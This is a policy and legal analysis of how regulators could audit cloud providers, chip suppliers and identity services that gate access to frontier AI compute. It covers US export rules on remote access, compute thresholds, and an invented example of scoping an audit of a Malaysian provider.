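# Auditing the Cloud Providers and Identity Services That Control Access to Frontier AI Compute

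## Who controls access to AI compute, and what an audit of them is

Developers train and run the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, on clusters of thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips, whose computing power is called compute. Many developers rent these chips from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing power by the hour. When the customer rents raw machines and brings its own software, the arrangement is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) puts the combined share of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud at about two-thirds of a world cloud market of roughly $180 billion, though much of that money pays for ordinary computing rather than AI.

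A gatekeeper is a company that decides who can use sensitive compute that another party owns or regulates. Cloud providers are gatekeepers, and chip sellers, data centre operators and identity services can be too. Governments have started to rely on gatekeepers to refuse certain customers and report on others. An audit of a gatekeeper is an independent check on whether it refuses the customers it must and whether its reports are true. Such audits are still new. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how private auditors could work for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, and notes that BIS has no system yet for accrediting them.

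### One request for 10,000 chips

A company that rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days would pay about $108 million at $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan (2023) assumed in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment they sent to BIS. They also estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in US policy at the time, would occupy 48,000 H100s for 60 days. The same run would take 288 days on 10,000 chips, so even this very large customer would get less than a third of the way to the threshold in 90 days.

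Chip sellers make their decisions long before the request arrives. Some buyers purchase directly from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from resellers supplied by a few big distributors. Each seller decides whether to supply the data centre but has little control after the sale. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller later does with the chips unless they knew that it meant to divert them.

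The chips then go into a data centre, whose operator supplies power, cooling and physical security. The operator may be the cloud provider itself or only the provider's landlord. A landlord controls which machines enter the building but may know nothing about who uses them remotely.

When the customer asks for its 10,000 chips, the cloud provider has to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. These establish who the customer is, what it wants the service for, and who its beneficial owner is (the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it). Providers generally do this work themselves, but digital identity systems often split it up. A credential issuer checks a company's identity or status and issues a digital proof that others accept. An access hub takes in proofs from several issuers and passes access decisions to several providers. For this request, the issuer would decide whether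 the company is what it claims to be, the hub would decide whether its proofs satisfy the rules, and the provider would decide whether to do business with it. Splitting the work saves effort but also spreads mistakes, because if the issuer vouches for a shell company, every provider that trusts the issuer will admit it.

According to Heim and Egan, ordering more than 512 chips in 2023 usually meant negotiating a contract with the provider, which in many cases designed the cluster for that one customer. The provider therefore knows about a large order before it switches on any machines, and this is the natural time to refuse it. However, some resellers buy cloud capacity and sell it under their own name, which is a different business from reselling chips. The provider's contract then names the reseller, which may be the only party that knows who the real user is.

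After the parties sign, the provider's scheduling software allocates machines and network links. During use, the provider can see power draw, traffic between machines and hours of operation, but it cannot normally see the customer's code or data. Because it bills by the chip-hour, it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done by multiplying chip-hours by the chip's peak speed. Heim and Egan suggest that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of any legal threshold. The provider can also shut off access in the middle of the contract, which the company that sold the chips cannot do.

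### Why regulators use intermediaries

A regulator has too few people to check the users of AI chips itself. Aarne and Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* reports that BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year, against millions of controlled items.

Governments faced with this sort of problem have often handed part of the job to private companies. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding, banks look for money laundering, and some countries require telephone companies to keep records of their customers' activity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to "compute providers", a term that covers both cloud providers and companies that supply large amounts of compute to themselves. Its reasoning is that a few providers serve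 many AI developers, and that the amount of compute customers use shows which few of them warrant a regulator's attention. It gives providers four roles.

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Guards buildings, updates firmware and runs firewalls, so that nobody steals a developer's model | Good enough against opportunists, probably not against state-backed hackers |
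| Record keeping | Keeps the billing and usage data that tie compute to a real customer | Already routine |
| Verification | Checks identities, the broad type of work and the amount of compute used | Likely feasible for large customers, but checking a particular dataset or model means looking at private code or data |
| Enforcement | Limits or cuts off a customer's access | Easy for a whole account, not yet possible for a single model without seeing inside the work |

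Security protects the customer, but the other three roles make the provider a check on the customer, which is a less comfortable position for a business. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a separate duty. A provider might keep its records private until it receives a legal demand, or the law might require it to report every large training run without being asked. The idea of auditing gatekeepers starts with their observation that a provider with these powers would itself need oversight. They suggested spot checks, investigations and perhaps licences.

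The identity check comes from a fuller proposal in Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which adapted the banks' system to AI. Above a threshold of total operations, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and a general statement of purpose. It would check these against government registries, watch for usage that did not fit the stated purpose, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. It would also record its refusals so that an investigator could later see whom it had turned away.

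They also took a warning from banking. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply. Evasion also rose sharply, as customers broke large payments into small ones to stay under the reporting limit.

The US government has adopted the idea in pieces, and not quite in the form its authors had in mind. A January 2021 executive order had already called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and the work stalled after industry objected. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI revived it, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules under which cloud providers would identify foreign customers and report their large training runs, including runs bought through resellers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion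 Rule* records the repeal of the 2023 order. What took hold instead came through export control:

- In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers to see a red flag where a cloud provider would use their chips to train AI models for companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries.
- A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed certain chip exports to China on conditions, one of them that the final recipient run rigorous KYC checks to keep out unauthorised remote users.
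- In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for chips that give companies from those countries remote access to large amounts of compute, starting at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, a figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The 10,000-chip request is more than thirteen times that size. But these measures are meant to identify customers from particular countries, while Egan and Heim also wanted to detect dangerous AI development at home.

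### What counts as an audit

In the strict sense, an auditor compares evidence with written requirements, called audit criteria, and reaches a finding that someone other than the audited company relies on. An auditor of a gatekeeper might pull a sample of customer files and check, for each one, whether staff identified the beneficial owner, screened the name against the government's lists and resolved any red flags before granting access.

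An inspection is narrower and more physical than an audit. The inspector goes to the data centre, counts servers and reads serial numbers. Auditors often use inspections, but an inspection alone cannot confirm the identity of the company renting the servers.

In certification, a body attests that a company's controls met a published standard, and customers or regulators then take the certificate as evidence. Cloud providers are familiar with this process. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), for instance, gives auditors procedures for assessing controls against security, privacy and compliance risks. A provider could do well on such controls and still rent 10,000 chips to a front company.

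Under continuous supervision, the last of the four, the regulator receives information at regular intervals and can ask questions at any time, as bank supervisors do. BIS has something close to this for the data centres it approves in advance as "validated end users", which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Auditing the companies that control access to compute differs from auditing an AI model or its developer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) examines how much access to models, data and compute outside auditors need to test AI systems and verify claims about them. An auditor of a company that controls access to compute can instead read contracts, ownership records and bills, without examining the model. The two kinds of audit overlap on one point, how much compute a developer used. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers audits of AI developers,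 says that less thorough audits will probably have to rely on the developer's own figure. The cloud provider's records are a second source for it.

An audit involves three parties. The regulator writes the criteria, decides who may audit and acts on the result. The auditor gathers evidence and reports. The auditee, here the gatekeeper, gives the auditor access to its records. In Aarne and Grunewald's scheme for auditing chips after export, the importer hires the auditor, while BIS accredits the auditor, approves its audit plan and can penalise it for failing to carry out the plan. They guess, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the programme. The scheme is attractive because private auditors would do most of the work, but the obvious worry is that the company being audited chooses its own auditor.

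An auditor in this position checks a checker. The provider vets its customers and the auditor tests the vetting, usually on a sample.

### Objections to relying on gatekeepers

Many of the largest AI developers own their chips or have close financial ties to the company that does. Google, for example, builds data centres for its own products. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that provider records do not cover compute on a developer's own premises or add up one customer's use across several providers. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules should cover in-house compute too, so that a company cannot escape them by declining to call itself a customer. They acknowledge that provider and developer then have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, and suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by the regulator. Covering in-house compute settles the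 legal question, but the auditor still has to do work that an independent provider would otherwise have done, because there is no second company with its own books between the developer and the regulator.

Another objection, which proponents accept, is that some dangerous uses need little compute. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that specialised models with modest compute needs already raised concerns about biochemical weapons, and that a threshold low enough to catch them would give the regulator more information than it could handle. Avellar and Grunewald describe checks on end use as one layer of enforcement, not the main safeguard against the most determined adversaries. Better auditing cannot fix this, because a provider may follow a compute threshold perfectly while a dangerous project stays below it. The case for gatekeepers therefore covers large-scale training and deployment, and other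 safeguards have to deal with the rest.

These rules also raise concerns about surveillance, because a provider that must know its customers and report on them is collecting intelligence for a government, often a foreign one. Allison and Triolo describe French AI experts warning President Macron that the US plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance. Supporters usually reply that providers already hold the billing data, that only a few big corporate customers cross a high threshold, and that a provider could report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This is a good answer as long as the threshold stays high, but the 2024 US proposal would have made providers verify the identity of every foreign IaaS customer. Even a narrow rule against companies from certain countries means asking many customers from other countries about their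 ownership.

### Negligent, dishonest or deceived

A cloud provider or identity service can let in the wrong customer because it was careless, dishonest, or deceived. These cases may look identical from outside, because in each one a company is using chips it should never have had. An auditor needs different tests for each.

Ordinary files can show negligence, such as staff skipping a screening step, accepting an incomplete ownership chart, or closing a warning without asking anyone. The auditor can draw a sample of customers, repeat the checks and count what staff missed. A company that was merely negligent has no particular reason to forge its records, so the auditor can use them as evidence.

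When a company is trying to deceive its auditor, its records can't be taken at face value. The clearest case so far comes from chip sales, not cloud services. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to replace machines that had already left. One defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. These are allegations, but reading more of the company's paperwork would not have exposed such a scheme. The auditor needs evidence that the company does not control, such as shipping records from other firms, a whistleblower, or a test that shows whether the server runs.

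A gatekeeper can also do its checks in good faith and be fooled. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) describes a separate March 2026 indictment over a front company in Thailand that allegedly bought controlled chips for shipment to China. The seller's file on such a buyer may be complete and honest but still wrong. In such cases the auditor has to check more than the file, either by tracing the customer's ownership independently or by sending in test applicants with false papers to see whether the checks catch them.

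The boundaries are not always clear. BIS guidance forbids "self-blinding", for instance telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the chips for. In its records, a company that does this appears only to have failed to ask questions, so the auditor will learn more from its sales staff than from its customer files. By contrast, a provider that took every required step and still admitted a front company may have broken no rule. The regulator then has to decide whether the audit criteria are strict enough.

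## The rules a gatekeeper is audited against

An auditor can fault a gatekeeper only for breaking a written requirement. For companies that rent out US-designed AI chips abroad, the main one is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect only a few weeks ago, on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, but BIS is taking comments until mid-January 2027 and may still amend it. The rule sets out the duties in detail but includes little about who may check compliance. Turning it into audit criteria requires working out who owes each duty, what evidence would show that they met it, and who may demand that evidence.

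Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The rule responds to this rental business. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips while operators there built data centres to sell computing power into China.

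### When a data centre's customers trigger a licence

The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), one of many law-firm guides to the rule, calls this threshold, about 750 H100s, notably low.

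A company counts as a restricted-country company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, among them China, Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore counts, and the auditor has to trace each company's ownership to its ultimate parent.

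Capacity counts whether it sits at one site or across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in each of two buildings needs a licence if the buildings work as one pool, but perhaps not if they run separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted-country customers from the rest. That may be sensible compliance, but it could also be a way to stay under the threshold. The auditor should ask for network diagrams and scheduler settings, and check that the machines are separated in practice as well as on paper.

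It's less clear whose use to add up. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to access by "a company", while other guides use the plural, and the rule's own preamble uses both. If an operator has four unrelated Chinese customers renting 300 H100s each, every customer is far below the threshold, but their total is well above it. BIS will have to settle which figure counts, and the total is the safer criterion until it does.

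BIS also reads the phrase "to or for" a restricted-country company broadly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. So if a Singaporean developer rents 2,000 H100s and supplies a model to a bank in Shanghai, the arrangement could need a licence even if the data centre's file on the developer is flawless. To check for this, an auditor must learn about the customer's customers, whom the provider may know nothing about. Katten recommends that operators get written statements of how customers will use the machines, and that contracts ban restricted-country use and resale, with rights to audit, suspend and terminate. Those contract terms may be the most practical way for a private auditor to get access.

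An older control, section 744.23, has no such threshold. Since 2023, it has required a licence for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. In the new preamble, BIS states that this includes chips for a data centre where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the total compute. A small data centre that has 600 H100s and rents 400 of them to a Chinese company stays under the 12 million threshold, but the company has well over half of the compute. The auditor therefore needs to know how much compute restricted-country companies can use at each site and what share of the site's capacity the largest of them takes.

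### What a supplier has to find out

The supplier's licence duty depends on "knowledge", which under US export rules includes awareness of a high probability (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). A supplier therefore can't excuse itself by showing that nobody confirmed the suspicion.

An auditor cannot inspect a state of mind, so it helps that BIS has added a documentation requirement to the standard. The supplier must obtain, and be able to produce, information about the foreign data centre's KYC checks, including whether persons from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, that is a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before going ahead, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited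 use.

The presumption works against the supplier, even though the data centre withholds the information. If suppliers obey the rule, a secretive data centre loses access to new chips. That is a serious threat to an operator that is expanding, but a weak one if the operator already has all the chips it wants. However, operators also have their own licence duty. WilmerHale explains that BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs authorisation even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Operators with US headquarters get no exception.

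The presumption gives the auditor a fairly clear test. The auditor can pick a shipment and ask for its file, which should contain KYC information from the data centre, dated before the shipment, and a record of how staff resolved any gap. But the rule requires the supplier to get "sufficient" information, and that word is hard to apply. A one-line assurance that no customer is Chinese is surely too little, and a full customer list with ownership charts is surely enough, but many files will fall in between.

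The questions a supplier has to ask also seem to go beyond what triggers the licence requirement. A data centre may need to include a Dutch company with a 15% Chinese shareholder in its answers even if that company is not a restricted-country company. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's summary treats any company owned or controlled by persons from the restricted countries as restricted, which would bring more customers into the total. An auditor who records the ownership facts separately from the legal conclusion won't have to repeat the work if BIS later picks one reading.

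Some duties are easier to test. A supplier that ships without a licence must send the recipient a notice and keep a record of it, so an auditor can check whether the notice is on file. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the notice must explain that use above the threshold for restricted-country companies needs BIS authorisation, that the operator must obtain it, and that the operator must follow BIS's KYC guidance. Receiving the notice also makes it harder for an operator to claim later that it did not know the rule.

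BIS can add to these duties by letter. Under an "is informed" provision, it may notify a particular company that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain recipients. The auditor should ask BIS as well as the company whether any such letter exists.

### Existing contracts and recommender systems

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, and they do not control when the decision is made. According to the Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), one question BIS has left open is what happens to operators that apply but do not receive a licence in time. The stated consequence is "future export restrictions", which again mainly affects operators that want more chips. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition an operator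 would break by carrying on.

An auditor visiting in January 2027 therefore can't treat an existing unlicensed service as a breach of the 90-day provision, but can check whether the operator has identified its restricted-country customers, totalled their compute and filed an application. Hardware shipments already in transit on the publication date could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, so an auditor sampling deliveries from late 2026 needs both the dispatch and arrival dates.

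The rule makes an exception for compute that restricted-country companies use only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed. The system must be designed and used exclusively for that purpose, and the exception does not cover anything that generates new text, images, software or other content. Anyone who relies on the exception must report to BIS the company's name, the aggregate TPP provided and the diligence performed.

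The auditor can easily check that the report exists, but confirming that the customer uses the chips for nothing else is much harder without seeing its code, because a cluster that ranks videos by day could train a language model at night. Katten also noticed that the preamble contradicts the exception, because it allows operators serving recommender systems to continue for 90 days and then requires a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before they rely on it.

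### Five countries and the UAE

For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips however the data centre intends to use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary may designate more countries, so an auditor should use the list in force on the date of each shipment.

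Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent do not need this licence if the exporter reports to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product, its export classification and TPP, the quantity, and the transaction date. This gives BIS a delivery record that the data centre did not write. If the reports show 8,000 chips going to a site and the operator's inventory lists 7,200, someone has to account for the other 800. The reports do not have to include serial numbers, so they can support a count but cannot show that a particular chip is still where the exporter sent it.

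BIS eased its rules for the UAE in July 2026. Most transfers of advanced chips there still need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. No licence is needed if the final recipient and all end users are on a list of approved entities in the regulations. *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* points out that being on the list does not override the data centre control. A listed operator in Abu Dhabi still needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

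### Whether BIS had the authority

For years BIS held that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. It reached that conclusion in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user.

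BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend its powers to remote access through the cloud. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed new legislation, and considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026 by an overwhelming majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), which Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) gives as 369 to 22. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

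BIS describes the rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls. The argument is reasonable for a supplier shipping new chips, because the United States has long controlled goods according to what the buyer will do with them. It is weaker for an operator that lawfully installed its chips years ago and has just signed a new tenant. Export rules treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer, which gives BIS some textual support. But no chip has moved, and the operator is selling the same service that BIS used to say it did not regulate. A legal challenge seems most likely to succeed in a case like this. An audit report that separates findings about shipments from findings about tenants would hold up better if such a challenge succeeded.

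Critics also dispute how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reads the older control. In the preamble, BIS maintains that section 744.23 "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the restricted-country company itself receives the chips. On that reading, a data centre that rented most of its capacity to a Chinese company in 2024 may have had unlicensed chips all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned renting. BIS's 2024 text gives the critics some support, since its example is a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating abroad, not a Chinese tenant in someone else's data centre.

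BIS now tells companies that broke the older rule to disclose the violation voluntarily, while Katten advises them to speak to a lawyer first. An operator that opens its old rental records to an auditor may be handing over evidence against itself, and it will cooperate more if it knows how far back the auditor will look. A regulator commissioning audits should therefore decide at the outset whether the audits will go back to 2023.

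There is also some doubt about who will interpret the rule. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the government was split on whether to issue the rule.

### The identity checks Commerce proposed in 2024

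Export rules cover chips that leave the United States. A Californian company that sells chips to a data centre in Virginia exports nothing, so the November rule appears not to reach a Chinese company that rents machines there. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have covered that customer, because it applied to US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) and their foreign resellers.

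Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme setting out how its staff determine whether a customer is foreign and how they verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. The provider would have collected customers' names, addresses, payment and contact details, and IP addresses, and kept the records for two years after an account closed or fell out of use. It would also have had to ensure that its foreign resellers ran their own programmes. Every year it would have certified to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its programme. Commerce could have asked to see the programme and assessed the provider's compliance, choosing which providers to assess based on its own view of the risk.

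The proposal would have suited an auditor well. The written programme would have supplied much of the criteria, and the certification would have been a signed claim that Commerce had a clear right to test. A weakness was that providers would have certified themselves, and a provider can faithfully follow a poor programme. But a regulator can read a poor programme and object to it. The November rule does not require anyone to write such a document for BIS.

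Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final version. The repeal of the 2023 order on AI removed the basis for the proposed reporting of large training runs. The proposed identity checks are based on the January 2021 order, which the repeal did not affect, so Commerce could still revive them.

### The programme that allowed site reviews

For two years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a scheme much closer to what an auditor would want. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User status. An approved data centre could receive chips without a separate licence for each delivery. In exchange, the operator kept inventory logs, reported regularly and accepted on-site reviews by US officials. US officials have no general power to enter a building in Jakarta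 or Dubai, but operators consented to these reviews when they applied.

In January 2025 the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), revised the programme. BIS split it into a "universal" version, which let US and some allied companies build data centres in most of the world under one approval, and a "national" version for named locations up to a set size, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Part of the reason was that one company may own the building, another may guard it, a third may own the servers, and others may manage network security or use the compute. That problem persists beyond the programme, because an auditor who questions only the operator will find that some of the answers are in another company's files.

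Some of the conditions were easy to test because an auditor could check them without arguing about what anyone knew. Holders of the universal version had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries. They also had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile carried in August 2026.

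The November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including the Data Center Validated End User programme, even though the programme predated the Diffusion Rule. The general validated end user programme remains. BIS once had operators' consent to visits, but it now relies mostly on documents that suppliers collect from operators.

BIS could use licence conditions to recover some of what it gave up, since it reviews applications under the data centre control case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on certain chip sales to China, makes licences depend on testing by a third-party laboratory as well as on the recipient's KYC checks. The laboratory tests the chips, not the recipient's honesty, but the rule shows that BIS is willing to make an outside check a condition of export. It could also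 make a licence for a Malaysian data centre depend on an annual audit.

### Duties outside the United States

Few other governments seem to have comparable rules. Malaysia comes closest. Its trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. The report gives this only one sentence, and much depends on the details. The two figures could at least be checked against each other. A data centre that declares few chips but draws a lot of power may have undeclared chips, and if it declares many but draws little, some may have gone elsewhere. Neither figure would show who rents the machines. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK can examine cloud companies that serve banks, but they are concerned with outages rather than forbidden customers.

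### Duties, evidence and audit rights

US export rules require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years and produce them when BIS asks. This formally applies to foreign companies too, but visiting a foreign site normally requires the host government's agreement, and BIS has few officers to send. A private auditor has no right of access under any of these rules unless a contract or a licence condition provides one.

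| Duty | Evidence that would show compliance | Does the law give anyone a right to audit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier gets a licence before sending chips to a data centre above the threshold | The licence, or customer, ownership and compute records showing that none was necessary | BIS can demand the supplier's records |
| Supplier obtains the data centre's KYC information | A file dated before the shipment, with any red flag resolved | BIS can demand the file; the supplier can question the data centre but has no right to inspect it |
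| Supplier notifies the recipient of the rule | A copy of the notice and proof of delivery | BIS can demand the copy |
| Operator gets a licence for restricted-country customers above the threshold (existing services: by 17 February 2027) | Contracts, bills, capacity allocations, and the licence or application | BIS can demand records; a site visit abroad normally needs the host government's agreement |
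| Company relying on the recommender exception reports to BIS | The report, plus evidence of what the customer actually ran | BIS receives the report; the exception creates no separate right to inspect the customer's work |
| Exporter files monthly reports for US-headquartered recipients in the five countries | Reports that match invoices, customs entries and the data centre's inventory | BIS receives the reports and can demand the records behind them |
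| Provider runs a customer identification programme (2024 proposal, not in force) | The written programme, annual certifications and customer files | Commerce would have had a right to assess compliance |
| Validated data centre keeps inventories and reports (removed November 2026) | Inventory logs, reports and the machines themselves | US officials could review the site |
| Malaysian data centre discloses GPU imports and power use (announced) | Customs entries and electricity bills | None reported so far |

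## Deciding what the audit covers

Before an audit begins, the auditor and the regulator have to agree on which companies, sites, customers, systems and months to examine, and how certain the findings must be. They record this in a scope statement. A provider that keeps a problematic subsidiary or building out of the statement can pass an honest audit of everything else.

Selat Cloud, an invented Malaysian provider, illustrates the choices. It has 5,000 H100s, with 1,500 at a site called North and 2,500 at a site called South, both in Johor, and 1,000 in a rented hall in Penang. Selat rents 400 of the chips at North to a Singaporean company and 500 of those at South to a Thai one. Both customers are subsidiaries of the same Chinese group.

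### Companies and sites

Selat is several companies. Selat Cloud signs the contracts, Selat Assets owns the servers, and Selat Property owns the land. Auditing only Selat Cloud would be cheap and would avoid disputes over access to the other companies' files, but it could miss the company that owes the licence duty. WilmerHale explains that this duty falls on anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it.

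BIS drew a very wide boundary in its abandoned approval scheme for data centres, measuring a company's computing power across all its subsidiaries and parents, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. That made sense for a cap on where a group could put its chips, but in an audit of customer checks it would pull in many companies that have no customers. A reasonable middle course is to include every group company that owns, runs or sells access to controlled chips, and to make Selat sign a list of the excluded companies. The auditor can then compare that list with the names on chip invoices.

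Visiting only the sites where Selat reports restricted-country customers would make the choice of sites depend on Selat's own labels, though it would save travel. It would also fail when sites work together, because the rule adds up access across linked data centres. Common ownership does not make two sites linked, as the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) points out.

Law firms paraphrase the test for linked sites differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists three abilities, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data, and joins them with "and", while Katten uses "or". Under Katten's wording, two sites that only back up each other's files might count as linked. The auditor should record each ability separately, and Selat should document how it applied the test.

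The November rule does not cover US sites, but if a US site shared a job queue with South, the auditor would still need that site's scheduling records to tell where a customer's work ran.

### Adding up the chips

BIS calculates total processing performance (TPP) for each chip as follows:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. The measure dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

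An auditor can easily put the wrong speed into the formula. AnJie Broad warns against using a manufacturer's advertised peak or "sparse" figures, which assume that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia's sparse figure for the H100 is double the ordinary one, so an auditor who used it would calculate that 379 chips are enough to pass the threshold, when the true number is 758. The working papers should therefore show where each speed came from.

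For Selat's two customers, the sums are:

| Site | H100s rented | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 6,332,800 |
| South | 500 | 7,916,000 |
| Both | 900 | 14,248,800 |

Neither site exceeds 12 million, but their combined total exceeds it by more than 2 million. Whether Selat needs a licence depends on whether the sites are linked and whether the two customers count together.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and AnJie Broad both conclude that the rule leaves the second point open. The rule defines aggregate TPP as a sum over chips without specifying whose chips to include. In its summary, WilmerHale counts the access that all covered companies receive, while Katten advises operators to track compute by customer group.

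The threshold could apply to each legal entity, each corporate group, or all restricted-country customers together. Selat is under it on the first reading and over it on the other two. The first reading looks weak, because it would let a Chinese group rent any amount of compute by setting up enough subsidiaries, and BIS wrote in the preamble that it wanted to stop companies avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The choice between the other two matters when the customers are unrelated. Until BIS answers, the auditor should report all three figures.

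The scope also has to specify which chips to count. The control covers only some AI chips. AnJie Broad's list of them runs from the older A100 to the GB300 and includes AMD's MI300X and MI325X. Covered US chips stay under the rule even in foreign-made servers. Total TPP can also jump without new customers or more chips. A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000 by National Law Review's figures, so if Selat replaces a customer's 300 H100s with 300 B300s, that customer's total rises from 4.7 million to 16.2 million.

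### Customers and the companies behind them

The audit has to draw on Selat's full customer list, including customers on free trials, customers who left during the year, and other companies in Selat's own group. Most of them may get only a light check. Testing only the customers Selat lists as restricted-country would be quicker, but that list would omit any customer Selat has wrongly classified, and those are the customers the auditor most needs to find.

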